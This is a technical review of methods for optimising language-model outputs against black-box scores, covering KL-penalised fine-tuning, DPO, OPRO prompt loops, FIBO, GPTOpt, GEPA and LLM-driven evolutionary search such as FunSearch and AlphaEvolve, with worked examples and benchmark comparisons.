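# Optimising language-model outputs against a black-box score without a learned reward model

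## Optimising a language model against a given score

Black-box optimisation searches for an input that gives a function a high value, using only the values the function returns. Language models have become a common source of candidates for these searches because text can represent many of the things people want to improve. A protein can be written as a string of amino-acid letters, a molecule in a one-line notation, and a quantum circuit or packing rule as a short program. The model produces a candidate, which a simulator, test suite or laboratory assay then scores. This loop repeats until the score is high enough or the trials run out.

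The word game Semantle is a small example of optimising against a black-box score. The player must find a hidden English word, and the only feedback on each guess is a number for how close it is in meaning. In *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game with a limited number of guesses. The hidden word might be "polyethylene", and the opening guesses "hope" (0.29), "golfing" (0.35) and "serum" (0.51). The score of 0.51 doesn't show whether the next guess should relate to medicine, liquids or laboratories.

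The *score*, or black-box objective, is a function $r(y)$ that assigns a number to an output $y$. The *evaluation budget* is the number of times the searcher may query the score. The searcher cannot try every possible output. For example, there are $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, proteins of 100 amino acids. Nor can the searcher follow a gradient, because text is discrete and the inside of the score is hidden. A pretrained model contributes a strong prior. For example, a coding model writes valid programs most of the time, while most random strings are not valid programs.

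### Policies, rollouts and adapters

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, and a random draw picks the next one. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt. One complete output drawn from the policy is a *rollout*. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities,

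$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

and software works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of token log-probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a rollout of probability 0.09, with log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

Policy-gradient methods use log-probabilities because they have a gradient and the score does not. The log-probability of a rollout is a smooth function of the model's weights, so a training program can compute which small change to the weights would make that rollout more likely. These methods score a batch of rollouts and raise the log-probabilities of those with a positive *advantage*, meaning those that scored above a baseline such as the batch average. This requires access to the weights, so someone who can only send prompts to a model over a network has to optimise the prompts instead.

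Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many methods train a *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a large frozen matrix $W$, the adapter adds a second, much thinner path:

$$Wh + BAh.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, then $A$ is 16 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 16. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

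### The objective and its penalty

When the weights are open to change, the standard objective is the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the starting point. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, a method that trains a group of policies together, write it in the usual form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

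Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the initial policy. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over rollouts $y$ from the current policy, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. If training has made a rollout 20 times as likely as it is under the reference model, the difference in log-probability is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.3 from that rollout's score.

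The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If each token of a 100-token output has probability one half under the reference model, the whole output has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. To be as likely under $\pi^*$ as an output with reference probability close to 1, it must score higher by $\beta \ln 10^{30}$, or about $69\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 6.9, which is impossible for a score that runs from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.001$ it is 0.069. The coefficient must therefore be chosen relative to the scale of the score, and values do not transfer between tasks. Menet and colleagues used 0.1 for molecule design, 0.001 for quantum circuits and 0.0001 for proteins and short texts.

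*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) gives three reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy where the learned reward is still valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic when the reward covers only style. The paper also describes an alternative to guessing $\beta$, in which the experimenter fixes a target for the divergence and a controller raises or lowers $\beta$ by at most 2% per step to hold it there.

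The argument about validity is much weaker when the score is the real objective, because the score is then valid for every output. The penalty still helps prevent *diversity collapse*, in which the policy concentrates on a few outputs before it has found better ones. But the best policy under the penalty is not the one with the highest expected score.

### Three things called a reward model, and a critic

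Researchers describe methods as "free of reward models" in at least three senses.

In its oldest use for language models, the term "reward model" means a neural network trained before optimisation to stand in for human judgment, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text and asked which was best. They then trained a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that output one number, to give the chosen continuation the highest number, and fine-tuned the policy against that network with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Their style tasks used 5,000 human comparisons to train the network, which then scored the policy's two million rollouts because there were too many for people to judge.

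The same work also replaces the human judges with an automatic sentiment classifier, and compares training the policy directly on the classifier with training it on a reward model learned from the classifier's choices. Training on the reward model did nearly as well after 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons. So a *learned reward model* of this kind makes it possible to train a policy from a limited number of judgments, and it isn't needed for that purpose when a program can score every rollout on request.

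A *surrogate* is a statistical model of the score, fitted during the search to the outputs scored so far and usually used to help decide what to try next. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) use a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which returns both a predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. (Thompson sampling means choosing each trial with the probability that it is the best one, given the observations so far.) The part of the uncertainty that more evaluations would remove is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and it shows where there is still something to learn. The surrogate starts with no data and is fitted to 16 scored outputs before fine-tuning begins. The method needs this surrogate and numerical features of each output from which to predict the score. It does not need a reward model, although Menet and colleagues listed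 it as needing one when they later compared methods in *POETS*.

The given score, which reinforcement-learning papers call the reward, may itself contain a trained model. The molecule tasks take their scores from random forests and a support vector machine, classifiers trained on data about known compounds and used in place of laboratory tests. Semantle takes its score from an *embedding model*, a network that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The search does not train these models and has no access to their internals, so it treats them as black boxes. A molecule can have high predicted activity without being active, and an optimiser can exploit that difference.

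A *critic*, or value model, is a network that learns, alongside the policy, to predict the reward the policy can expect from a given prompt or half-written output. Training subtracts that prediction from the actual reward to get a less noisy advantage. The critic's target changes as the policy improves, whereas a surrogate estimates how good a particular output is, which doesn't depend on the policy. PPO normally uses a critic, and GRPO replaces it with the average reward of a group of rollouts. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* includes a baseline called "actor critic", but its "critic" is a surrogate, because the baseline trains the policy on the mean prediction of the Gaussian process.

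Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also does without a separate reward model, and a newcomer could easily file it with the methods for black-box scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the closed form above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which no one can compute. But it is the same for all outputs to one prompt, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's. That leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and on pairs in which people preferred an output $y_w$ to an output $y_l$:

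$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The pairs come from a fixed dataset. Training draws no new outputs and queries no score, so DPO as published has no means of finding out how good a new kind of output is. An experimenter could manufacture pairs by scoring outputs and marking the higher of each two as preferred, at the price of throwing away how much higher it was. The identity between policies and rewards has a second life in *POETS*, where it lets a group of policies carry uncertainty about the score.

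### Choices to settle before the first evaluation

The most consequential choice is whether the goal is one excellent output or a better policy. Someone designing a protein wants a sequence and doesn't need the model after finding it. Someone training a model on competition mathematics wants it to answer questions it has not yet seen, so no single output is valuable in itself. Evolutionary search over outputs serves only the first goal, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can serve either goal, but success has to be judged differently for each. For example, a policy that ends up writing the same excellent sequence every time has succeeded as a search tool but would be useless as an assistant.

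Given that choice, the measure of progress is the *best-seen score* after $t$ evaluations, $\max_{\tau \le t} r(y_\tau)$, rather than the policy's average score. Suppose one policy always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1. The second policy averages only 0.27, but after 20 evaluations it has an 88% chance of having produced a 0.9, which makes it the better policy for a protein designer.

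A high average score guarantees, with high probability, a high best score. Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) proved a bound to this effect in their paper on BOReFT, a method that steers a frozen model by altering its internal activations. For a score between 0 and 1 and 500 evaluations, the bound implies at most a one-in-twenty chance that the best output scores more than 0.055 below the run's average expected score. A run with a high best score can still have a low average.

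Best-seen curves also make a method look better than it is, because they can never go down. Plain sampling from an untrained model produces a rising curve too, so every such plot should include it as a baseline. Evaluations should be totalled across repeated runs, since the best result of five runs with 500 evaluations each took 2,500 evaluations to find.

Invalid outputs also need a score. In *BOReFT*, Agarwal and colleagues give 0 to a string that does not describe a molecule, and *MiGrATe* (2025), a method that fine-tunes on a single problem during the search, does the same. Zero works in these cases because valid scores cannot go below it. In bin packing, the score is the negative of the number of wasted bins, so a default of 0 would give every program that crashes the best possible score. For that task, Menet and colleagues instead apply a penalty for syntax errors and time-outs.

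A very harsh penalty causes its own problems in methods that compare rollouts within a batch. If one output scores −100 and fifteen others score between 0 and 1, the average falls to about −6, and against that baseline all the valid outputs look almost equally good. Another option is to prompt the model to retry when an output is invalid or repeats an earlier one, as Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do. Comparisons with other methods are then of little use unless researchers state whether failed attempts count against the budget.

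Scores differ in how much information each query provides. A laboratory assay is noisy, so repeated measurements of the same molecule give different readings. Most of the benchmark scores are exact, but a method can still encounter noise when using them. Agarwal and colleagues point this out for *BOReFT*, where the search chooses a setting of the model and the model then samples an output, so one setting yields different scores on different draws. When the score itself is noisy, the best observed value is probably too high, because the top output ranks first partly through a lucky reading, and the leading candidates need to be measured again.

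A *sparse* score is zero for almost every output, such as a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If every rollout in a batch fails, the batch contains no information about which direction to update the model. A *dense* score gives partial credit. The fraction of unit tests that a program passes is dense in principle, but it has few possible values when there are few tests. The programming problems in *POETS* have on average 2.65 tests available for training, which allows only three or four distinct scores.

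Evaluations, generated tokens and GPU time are separate resources, and a method can use little of one and a lot of another. In its unbatched form, the fine-tuning method of Menet, Terzić and colleagues generates 16 outputs per step and submits one of them for scoring. The extra generation is worthwhile if scoring requires synthesising a protein, but not if it only requires running a formula. On the quantum-circuit task in *POETS*, the language-model methods took between 7.1 and 31.3 seconds for each batch of 16 circuits, so two methods that score equally well after the same number of evaluations can differ in running time by a factor of four. For a laboratory that tests 16 samples at once, the number of rounds also matters.

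Tuning hyperparameters also uses evaluations. For protein search, Menet and colleagues tried three learning rates for the main weights and three for the adapter. Such trial runs are harmless when the score is free to compute, but with a real assay they could use up the whole evaluation budget. Published sample-efficiency curves normally exclude them.

It helps to hold back a second score that the optimiser never sees, because a search can exploit quirks of the score it does see. In bin packing, the search gets feedback on sequences of 5,000 items and the check uses sequences of 10,000. The programming problems have an average of 37.35 private tests each, kept separate from the public ones. A held-back score is an independent check only if nobody uses it to make decisions. Menet and colleagues broke this rule slightly by using accuracy on the private tests to choose the main learning rate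 for the programming problems, but they gave the same rate to both methods under comparison, which limits the effect on the comparison.

### Methods that require instruction following

Some methods give the model a prompt containing earlier outputs, perhaps with their scores, and a request to combine two of them or propose something better. These methods *require instruction following*, meaning they work only with a model that can act on such a request.

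ProtGPT2, a 738-million-parameter model trained on protein sequences, cannot follow English instructions about crossover or mutation. Given only a marker that separates one text from the next, it generates amino acids, drawing on what it has learned about natural proteins. Methods that adjust weights can use it directly, since they need only rollouts and log-probabilities. For the prompt-based methods, both groups led by Menet had to substitute general-purpose Qwen3 models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Their protein comparisons therefore pair one method with a specialist model and the other with a general-purpose model, so part of any difference in results is due to the models.

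### Six recurring test tasks

The same few tasks recur in this literature. Several compare two texts by the *cosine similarity* of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

| Task | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ refinement | A short answer to "How do I reset my password?" | Cosine similarity to a hidden reference answer |
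| Protein search | An amino-acid sequence | Negative of the instability index, a formula computed from the sequence |
| Quantum circuit design | A program that builds a circuit of six or seven qubits | Negative of the simulated energy of the state the circuit prepares, under a hidden energy function |
| Molecule design | A SMILES string, the one-line notation for a molecule | Predicted activity or binding strength against a target protein, in some versions combined with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis |
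| Bin packing | A Python function that ranks the open bins for each arriving item | Negative of the share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum |
| Semantle | One English word | Cosine similarity to a hidden word |

None of these scores comes from a physical measurement. The instability index, for example, is a formula for estimating stability, and nobody synthesised the proteins that score well on it. The tasks therefore take little enough compute to repeat with 25 random seeds, as both Menet groups did, but the results don't show how the methods would perform with a slow, noisy assay that sometimes fails.

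Tasks with the same name also differ between papers. Menet, Terzić and colleagues introduced the quantum task with six qubits and a coding model, while *POETS* uses seven qubits and a general model. For molecules, *POETS* multiplies predicted activity by drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, so a molecule that cannot be synthesised scores poorly however high its predicted activity. *BOReFT* scores predicted activity alone, and *MiGrATe* combines drug-likeness with a simulated binding strength. For Semantle, *MiGrATe* has a budget of 1,000 words and *BOReFT* has 500. The two also measure similarity with different embedding models, so their similarity scores are not directly comparable.

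## Putting past outputs and their scores in the prompt

The simplest way to use a score is to put earlier outputs and their scores in a prompt and ask the model for a better output. A program then scores the new output and adds both to the list for the next prompt. This works without access to the model's weights, but the model has to do all the optimisation itself. It must infer from the scores what the good outputs have in common, and choose between refining them and trying something new.

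### The OPRO loop

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, called the method OPRO, for "optimization by prompting". They mainly used it to search for instructions that improve a model's accuracy. In that search, an output is an instruction such as "Let's solve the problem", and its score is the percentage of training questions that a model answers correctly with the instruction attached.

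1. The program assembles a *meta-prompt*. It contains a description of the task, three example questions, the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, and a request for a new instruction that scores higher.
2. It sends the meta-prompt to the model eight times, which gives up to eight new instructions.
3. It scores each new instruction and adds it to the record.
4. It repeats, by default for 200 steps.

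One run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, started from the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which had an accuracy of 60.5%. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", with 78.2%. The full 200 steps involve scoring 1,600 instructions on about 260 questions each, or roughly 420,000 answers, so the search takes considerable compute even though it doesn't train a model.

To test whether the model could have found good instructions by guessing, without using the scores, Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once from a meta-prompt containing only the starting instruction. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction. On a set of sports questions, the best of the 50 reached 84%, while OPRO reached 88% by its fourth step. The feedback helped on both tasks, but much more on GSM8K.

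### Order, temperature and repeats

Yang and colleagues list past instructions from worst to best, which worked better than the reverse or a random order. They attribute this to models giving more weight to text near the end of a prompt. Showing the scores also worked better than showing only the ranking. For a fixed total of scored instructions, eight proposals per step did best overall. More proposals per step leave fewer steps in which to learn from the results.

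*Temperature* controls how random the model's draws are. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of picking less likely ones. Yang and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 2, and 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5 the search often stayed on one instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 the model more often ignored the history. These experiments covered two tasks, with three repetitions and models from 2023, so these settings are reasonable starting points but may need adjusting.

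When asked for a new answer, models sometimes wrote that they were giving one and then repeated an old one. In a test where the model had to find two hidden numbers, GPT-4 needed about 50 steps on the hardest setting, with eight requests per step. Those roughly 400 requests produced only about 116 distinct pairs. Repeats almost disappeared when the model wrote out a comparison between its proposal and every earlier one. A safer method is for the program to keep its own table of everything tried and reject duplicates before scoring them. The program should also ignore any score the model writes, because models fabricated scores as well.

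### One round by hand

For example, suppose the task is to find the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of a hidden line through (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). The score is minus the sum of the squared errors at these points, so a perfect answer scores 0. The meta-prompt lists four earlier attempts, from worst to best.

| $w$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | −140 |
| 6 | 3 | −66 |
| 5 | 3 | −20 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 |

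The pattern suggests lowering $w$ again. Suppose the model returns (3, 3), (4, 3), (4, 4) and (3, 4). The program drops (4, 3) because it is already in the table. The pair (3, 3) predicts 6, 9 and 12, each 2 too low, so it scores −12. The pair (4, 4) scores −5 and (3, 4) scores −3. The round has used three evaluations, and the best-seen score is still −2.

The next prompt is much more useful, however. Its four best attempts are (3, 3), (4, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Every pair in the old list had $b = 3$, so the list contained no information about the effect of $b$. In the new list, raising $b$ from 3 to 4 gains 9 points when $w$ is 3 and loses 3 points when $w$ is 4. A model that follows this pattern will try (3, 5), which scores 0.

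A search that changed only one number at a time, by 1, would have stayed at (4, 3), because every such change makes the score worse. Yang and colleagues saw searches stall like this when all the listed pairs shared a value of $w$ or $b$. Including more past attempts and sampling several proposals per step both made this less likely.

### What a longer history costs

The list of past outputs cannot grow forever. If each output takes 200 tokens and the program scores eight per round, the full history reaches 200,000 tokens after 125 rounds. Sending the full history in just one request per round uses about 12.4 million tokens over those 125 rounds, while sending only the best 20 outputs uses about half a million.

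Truncation removes the failures, which often help a search avoid bad regions. It also makes the list more uniform. In Yang and colleagues' runs, after one much better instruction appeared, the model wrote others like it, and these gradually pushed the worse ones out of the prompt. That raises the average quality of the proposals, which is good if the search has found the right region. If it has not, the prompt fills with 20 variations on a mediocre idea, causing diversity collapse without any change to the weights. A program can reserve some places in the list for outputs that differ from the leaders, or let a separate algorithm decide where to look, as BOPRO does with Bayesian optimisation.

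### FIBO and Thompson sampling

*Bayesian optimisation* normally alternates between fitting a surrogate to the results so far and searching for the input that maximises an *acquisition function*, a rule that weighs predicted score against uncertainty. *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling* (Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2025) replaces both steps with a trained network. Its method, FIBO (fully in-context Bayesian optimisation), takes a set of scored inputs and outputs a guess at the location of the optimum.

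The network learns from synthetic problems. A program draws a random function from a Gaussian process, numerically finds the input $x_*$ that maximises it, and evaluates the function at random inputs to make a dataset $D$. It keeps only the pair $(D, x_*)$. The network is a transformer that summarises $D$, followed by a *normalising flow*, which turns random noise into a sample from a learned distribution. Training raises the probability $p_\theta(x_* \mid D)$ that the network assigns to the true optimum.

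Thompson sampling usually means drawing one plausible function from the surrogate and testing the input where that function peaks. If 70% of the functions consistent with the data peak on the left, this procedure tries the left 70% of the time. The draw therefore comes from $p(x_* \mid D)$, the distribution of the optimum given the data. FIBO learns this distribution, because its training loss splits into two parts:

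$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x_* \mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_* \mid D)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_* \mid D)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The constant doesn't depend on the network, so lowering the loss always brings the network's distribution closer to the true one. At the minimum, a sample from the network is a Thompson sample.

The proof identifies the target of training but does not bound how close a real network gets to it. It also holds only for the functions that the training program draws, so it gives no assurance for a score with sharp cliffs, which are rare in those functions. The training datasets also contain inputs spread evenly over the domain, whereas a real search soon concentrates on points near the most promising inputs. On low-dimensional continuous problems, FIBO roughly matched search with a Gaussian process in a small fraction of the computing time, but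 it cannot generate proteins or programs.

The name "FIBO" now also refers to a second method, a baseline in *POETS*. This baseline is a language model whose prompt contains the strongest candidates so far and their scores, much like OPRO. Menet and colleagues describe it as approximating Thompson sampling and mark it as aware of uncertainty, but the original method's guarantee does not carry over. The language model was not trained on pairs of datasets and optima, so there is no reason to expect its proposals to follow $p(x_* \mid D)$. The prompt also omits the weaker results, so the proposals are not conditioned on all of $D$.

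The same comparison rates this baseline's risk of collapse as high. That conflicts with the reason Menet and colleagues give in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* for recommending Thompson sampling for batches, which is that independent draws naturally differ from one another. A poor result for "FIBO" in these comparisons is evidence about prompting a language model, not about Sutter and colleagues' network.

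### How good the model has to be

How well the prompt loop works depends heavily on the model's ability. Yang and colleagues tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. All three models solved every 10-point problem. With 50 points, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the best known, GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, and those of text-bison, a Google model, were 220% longer. A simple hand-written rule that inserts the farthest point next came within 10% of the best known length.

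*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the GSM8K search with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that small-scale LLMs have limitations as optimisers.

The model doesn't have to be instruction-tuned. Yang and colleagues also used a version of PaLM 2 without instruction tuning, giving it the past outputs and their scores as a list to continue. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 75% within 13 steps. The model must still have learned what numbers mean, which rules out one trained only on proteins.

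Newer models still have difficulty with purely numerical problems. In *GPTOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B the coordinates and scores of past trials without saying what the numbers stood for. Both models struggled to explore promising regions. Llama predicted scores reasonably well, but its estimates of its own uncertainty were very poor, and an optimiser needs those estimates to tell an unexplored region from a bad one. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) offers a way to diagnose such failures by separating failure to grasp a problem's structure from errors in execution. In the line-fitting example, a model that misses the trade-off between slope and intercept has failed to grasp the structure, while one that identifies the trade-off but returns (4, 3) again has made an error in execution.

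Meindl and colleagues trained the model in the missing skill. They ran Bayesian optimisation on synthetic functions with ten variants of the acquisition function, kept the most successful runs, and expanded them to about two million examples by flipping axes and reordering points. They then trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce each step, including the Gaussian process's predicted mean and standard deviation. Training took about seven days on two H200 GPUs.

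At each step, the model makes four proposals, and the program tests the one with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which a proposal should beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best score is 0.60. A proposal with a predicted mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.002. One with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has an expected improvement of 0.023, so the program tests the second despite its lower mean.

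GPTOpt's uncertainty estimates were about as good as a Gaussian process's, and its searches were competitive with the best Bayesian optimisers. A Gaussian process takes far less compute, so the best reason to use GPTOpt is that it can also use a written description of the problem. On 25 problems of tuning machine-learning software, it did better when the prompt explained what the parameters meant. Meindl and colleagues designed it for budgets of up to 50 evaluations, and it handles only continuous problems with at most ten parameters, so it improves the numerical side of the prompt loop but doesn't help with searching over text.

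### Feedback richer than a number

Many scoring programs produce useful text before they produce a number. For example, a compiler prints an error message before the test suite records a 0. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this otherwise discarded text to improve the prompts of a system that makes one or more calls to a language model, without changing the model's weights.

At each step, GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on three training examples. It collects the model's reasoning, the tool outputs, the scores and any text from the evaluator. A language model uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same three examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

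GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite counteracts clustering. It keeps prompts that score best on at least one validation example, removes those that another prompt dominates, and samples the rest in proportion to how many examples they lead. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a problem that the others fail. Across four tasks, this rule averaged 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always rewriting the best prompt.

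Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trains the weights from scores alone, using the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Benchmark | Text the evaluator adds | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | Relevant documents not yet found | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (fact-checking) | Documents found and still missing | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | Separate quality and privacy scores | 86.7 | 91.9 |
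| IFBench (following constraints) | Constraints met and missed | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | None described | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | None described | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts per task, and GRPO used 24,000, about six times as many. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" includes only the rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best prompt on IFBench, and a user wouldn't know then that the search could stop. GRPO's budget was also modest, since Agrawal and colleagues say it has used hundreds of thousands of rollouts elsewhere.

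The lead is largest where the feedback lists the missing documents, and it disappears on the maths tasks. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the extra information, although the tasks differ in other ways and AIME-2025 has only 30 questions. No version of GEPA was run without the text, so the experiments can't confirm this. The way a method uses the text also matters. On GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad, another prompt optimiser, received the same kind of feedback as GEPA but averaged 59.1, compared with GEPA's 65.2. That was hardly more than the 58.7 of MIPROv2, which relies on scores.

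GEPA can also search for individual outputs if the problems to be solved serve as both its training and validation sets. Agrawal and colleagues tried this on programs for an AMD processor, using compiler errors to trigger searches of the technical manuals. GPT-4o's programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average when the model revised its own attempts without GEPA, and 30.5% with it. In February 2026 GEPA gained an interface, optimize_anything, that extends it from prompts to text in general. A score like Semantle's comes with no evaluator text for GEPA to use.

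## Evolutionary search with the model as mutation operator

In OPRO, the model has to work out from a list of scores where to look next. In evolutionary search, an ordinary program makes that choice. It keeps a *population* of scored outputs, picks good ones as parents, and prompts the model, which only has to write a plausible new output that combines or alters them.

Evolutionary algorithms are much older than language models and traditionally made changes at random. Random changes ruin most text. One baseline that Menet and colleagues tried replaces each character with probability 0.05, so a 200-character program goes without a substitution about once in 28,500 attempts. A language model, by contrast, can rewrite the rule inside a loop and still return a program that runs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) gives the usual terms, *mutation* for when the model edits one parent and *crossover* for when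 it combines ideas from two or more.

### One generation of EvoSearch

EvoSearch is a small implementation that Menet and colleagues use as a baseline in *POETS*.

1. The program starts the population with one example in the right format, such as a sample answer or an empty circuit.
2. It draws three candidates at random and makes the highest-scoring one a parent. This is *tournament selection*. A second draw of three gives the second parent.
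3. It puts both parents in a prompt that asks the model to combine them, mutate the result and return something new.
4. It scores the child and adds it to the population.
5. Once the population exceeds 128, it removes the weakest member.

The program runs 16 of these rounds at a time. The prompt contains the two parents but no scores and no history.

For example, take the FAQ task with a population of six instead of 128. The scores are invented.

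| Candidate | Main content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Contact the support team | 0.48 |
| B | Click "Forgot Password" on the login page | 0.71 |
| C | Look in the spam folder for the email | 0.59 |
| D | Open the account settings | 0.52 |
| E | Enter your registered email address | 0.66 |
| F | Choose a strong new password | 0.55 |

The first tournament draws A, C and F, so C becomes a parent. The second draws B, D and F, so B becomes the other parent. The model writes an answer that tells the user to click the link and then look in the spam folder. This child scores 0.78, and the program adds it and removes A. The round used one evaluation and raised the best-seen score from 0.71 to 0.78. C ranked only third, but it contained a sentence that the leader lacked. If the child had scored 0.45, the program would have removed it immediately.

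Tournament selection favours good candidates without excluding the rest. A candidate from the bottom half wins only when all three entrants come from the bottom half, which happens one time in eight, while the top quarter supplies about 58% of parents. In a population of 128, the best candidate enters about 2% of tournaments. An earlier version of the baseline kept only the ten fittest candidates, so the best one entered about 30% of tournaments and the search concentrated on it much faster. Tournaments also use only the order of the scores, so a harsh penalty for crashed programs does not distort selection as it would a batch average.

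### FunSearch and its islands

EvoSearch is a simplified version of FunSearch, which *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applied to open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, the largest such sets have four vectors, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions, there are around $3^{1600}$ possibilities to search.

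In FunSearch, the model writes a short function that gives every vector a priority, rather than listing the vectors for the set directly. A fixed *skeleton* program goes through the vectors in priority order and adds each one that keeps the set valid. Every priority function that runs therefore produces a valid cap set, and the score is the size of that set. A small edit to the function can change the whole set.

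The prompt is code containing two earlier functions, the worse named `priority_v0` and the better `priority_v1`, followed by the header of `priority_v2`, whose body the model writes. Two examples worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

FunSearch divides its population into *islands*, which evolve separately, and takes both parents from the same island. It periodically deletes every program on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of a leading program from a surviving one. Until the next reset, a mediocre idea that spreads quickly can dominate only its own island.

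FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It also raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. These results took on the order of a million samples, with 15 processes generating programs and 150 scoring them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, a pattern that would have been much harder to see in a list of vectors. They used this symmetry to improve the bound further.

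### AlphaEvolve and the open systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extends the loop from one function to whole programs. The model returns edits to a file, and the system combines a fast model, which supplies many ideas, with a stronger one. It also scores programs in stages. If a full evaluation takes ten minutes and a 30-second test rejects 80% of candidates, evaluating a thousand candidates takes 2,500 minutes instead of 10,000. However, the short test may reject some programs that would have done well on the full one.

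*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the database balances score against variety. Besides islands, it can use *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program competes only with other short programs.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. DeepMind has said that thousands of samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, compared with a million for FunSearch. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) points out that the budget behind each result is unknown.

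ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is an open system designed to use few evaluations, partly by rejecting proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. Its best-known run packed 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii summed to 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, in 150 generations costing about $12. But its default prompt contained expert hints, including the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. When Gideoni and colleagues reran it, it reached the same packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them, so the low number of evaluations partly reflects what people already knew about the problem.

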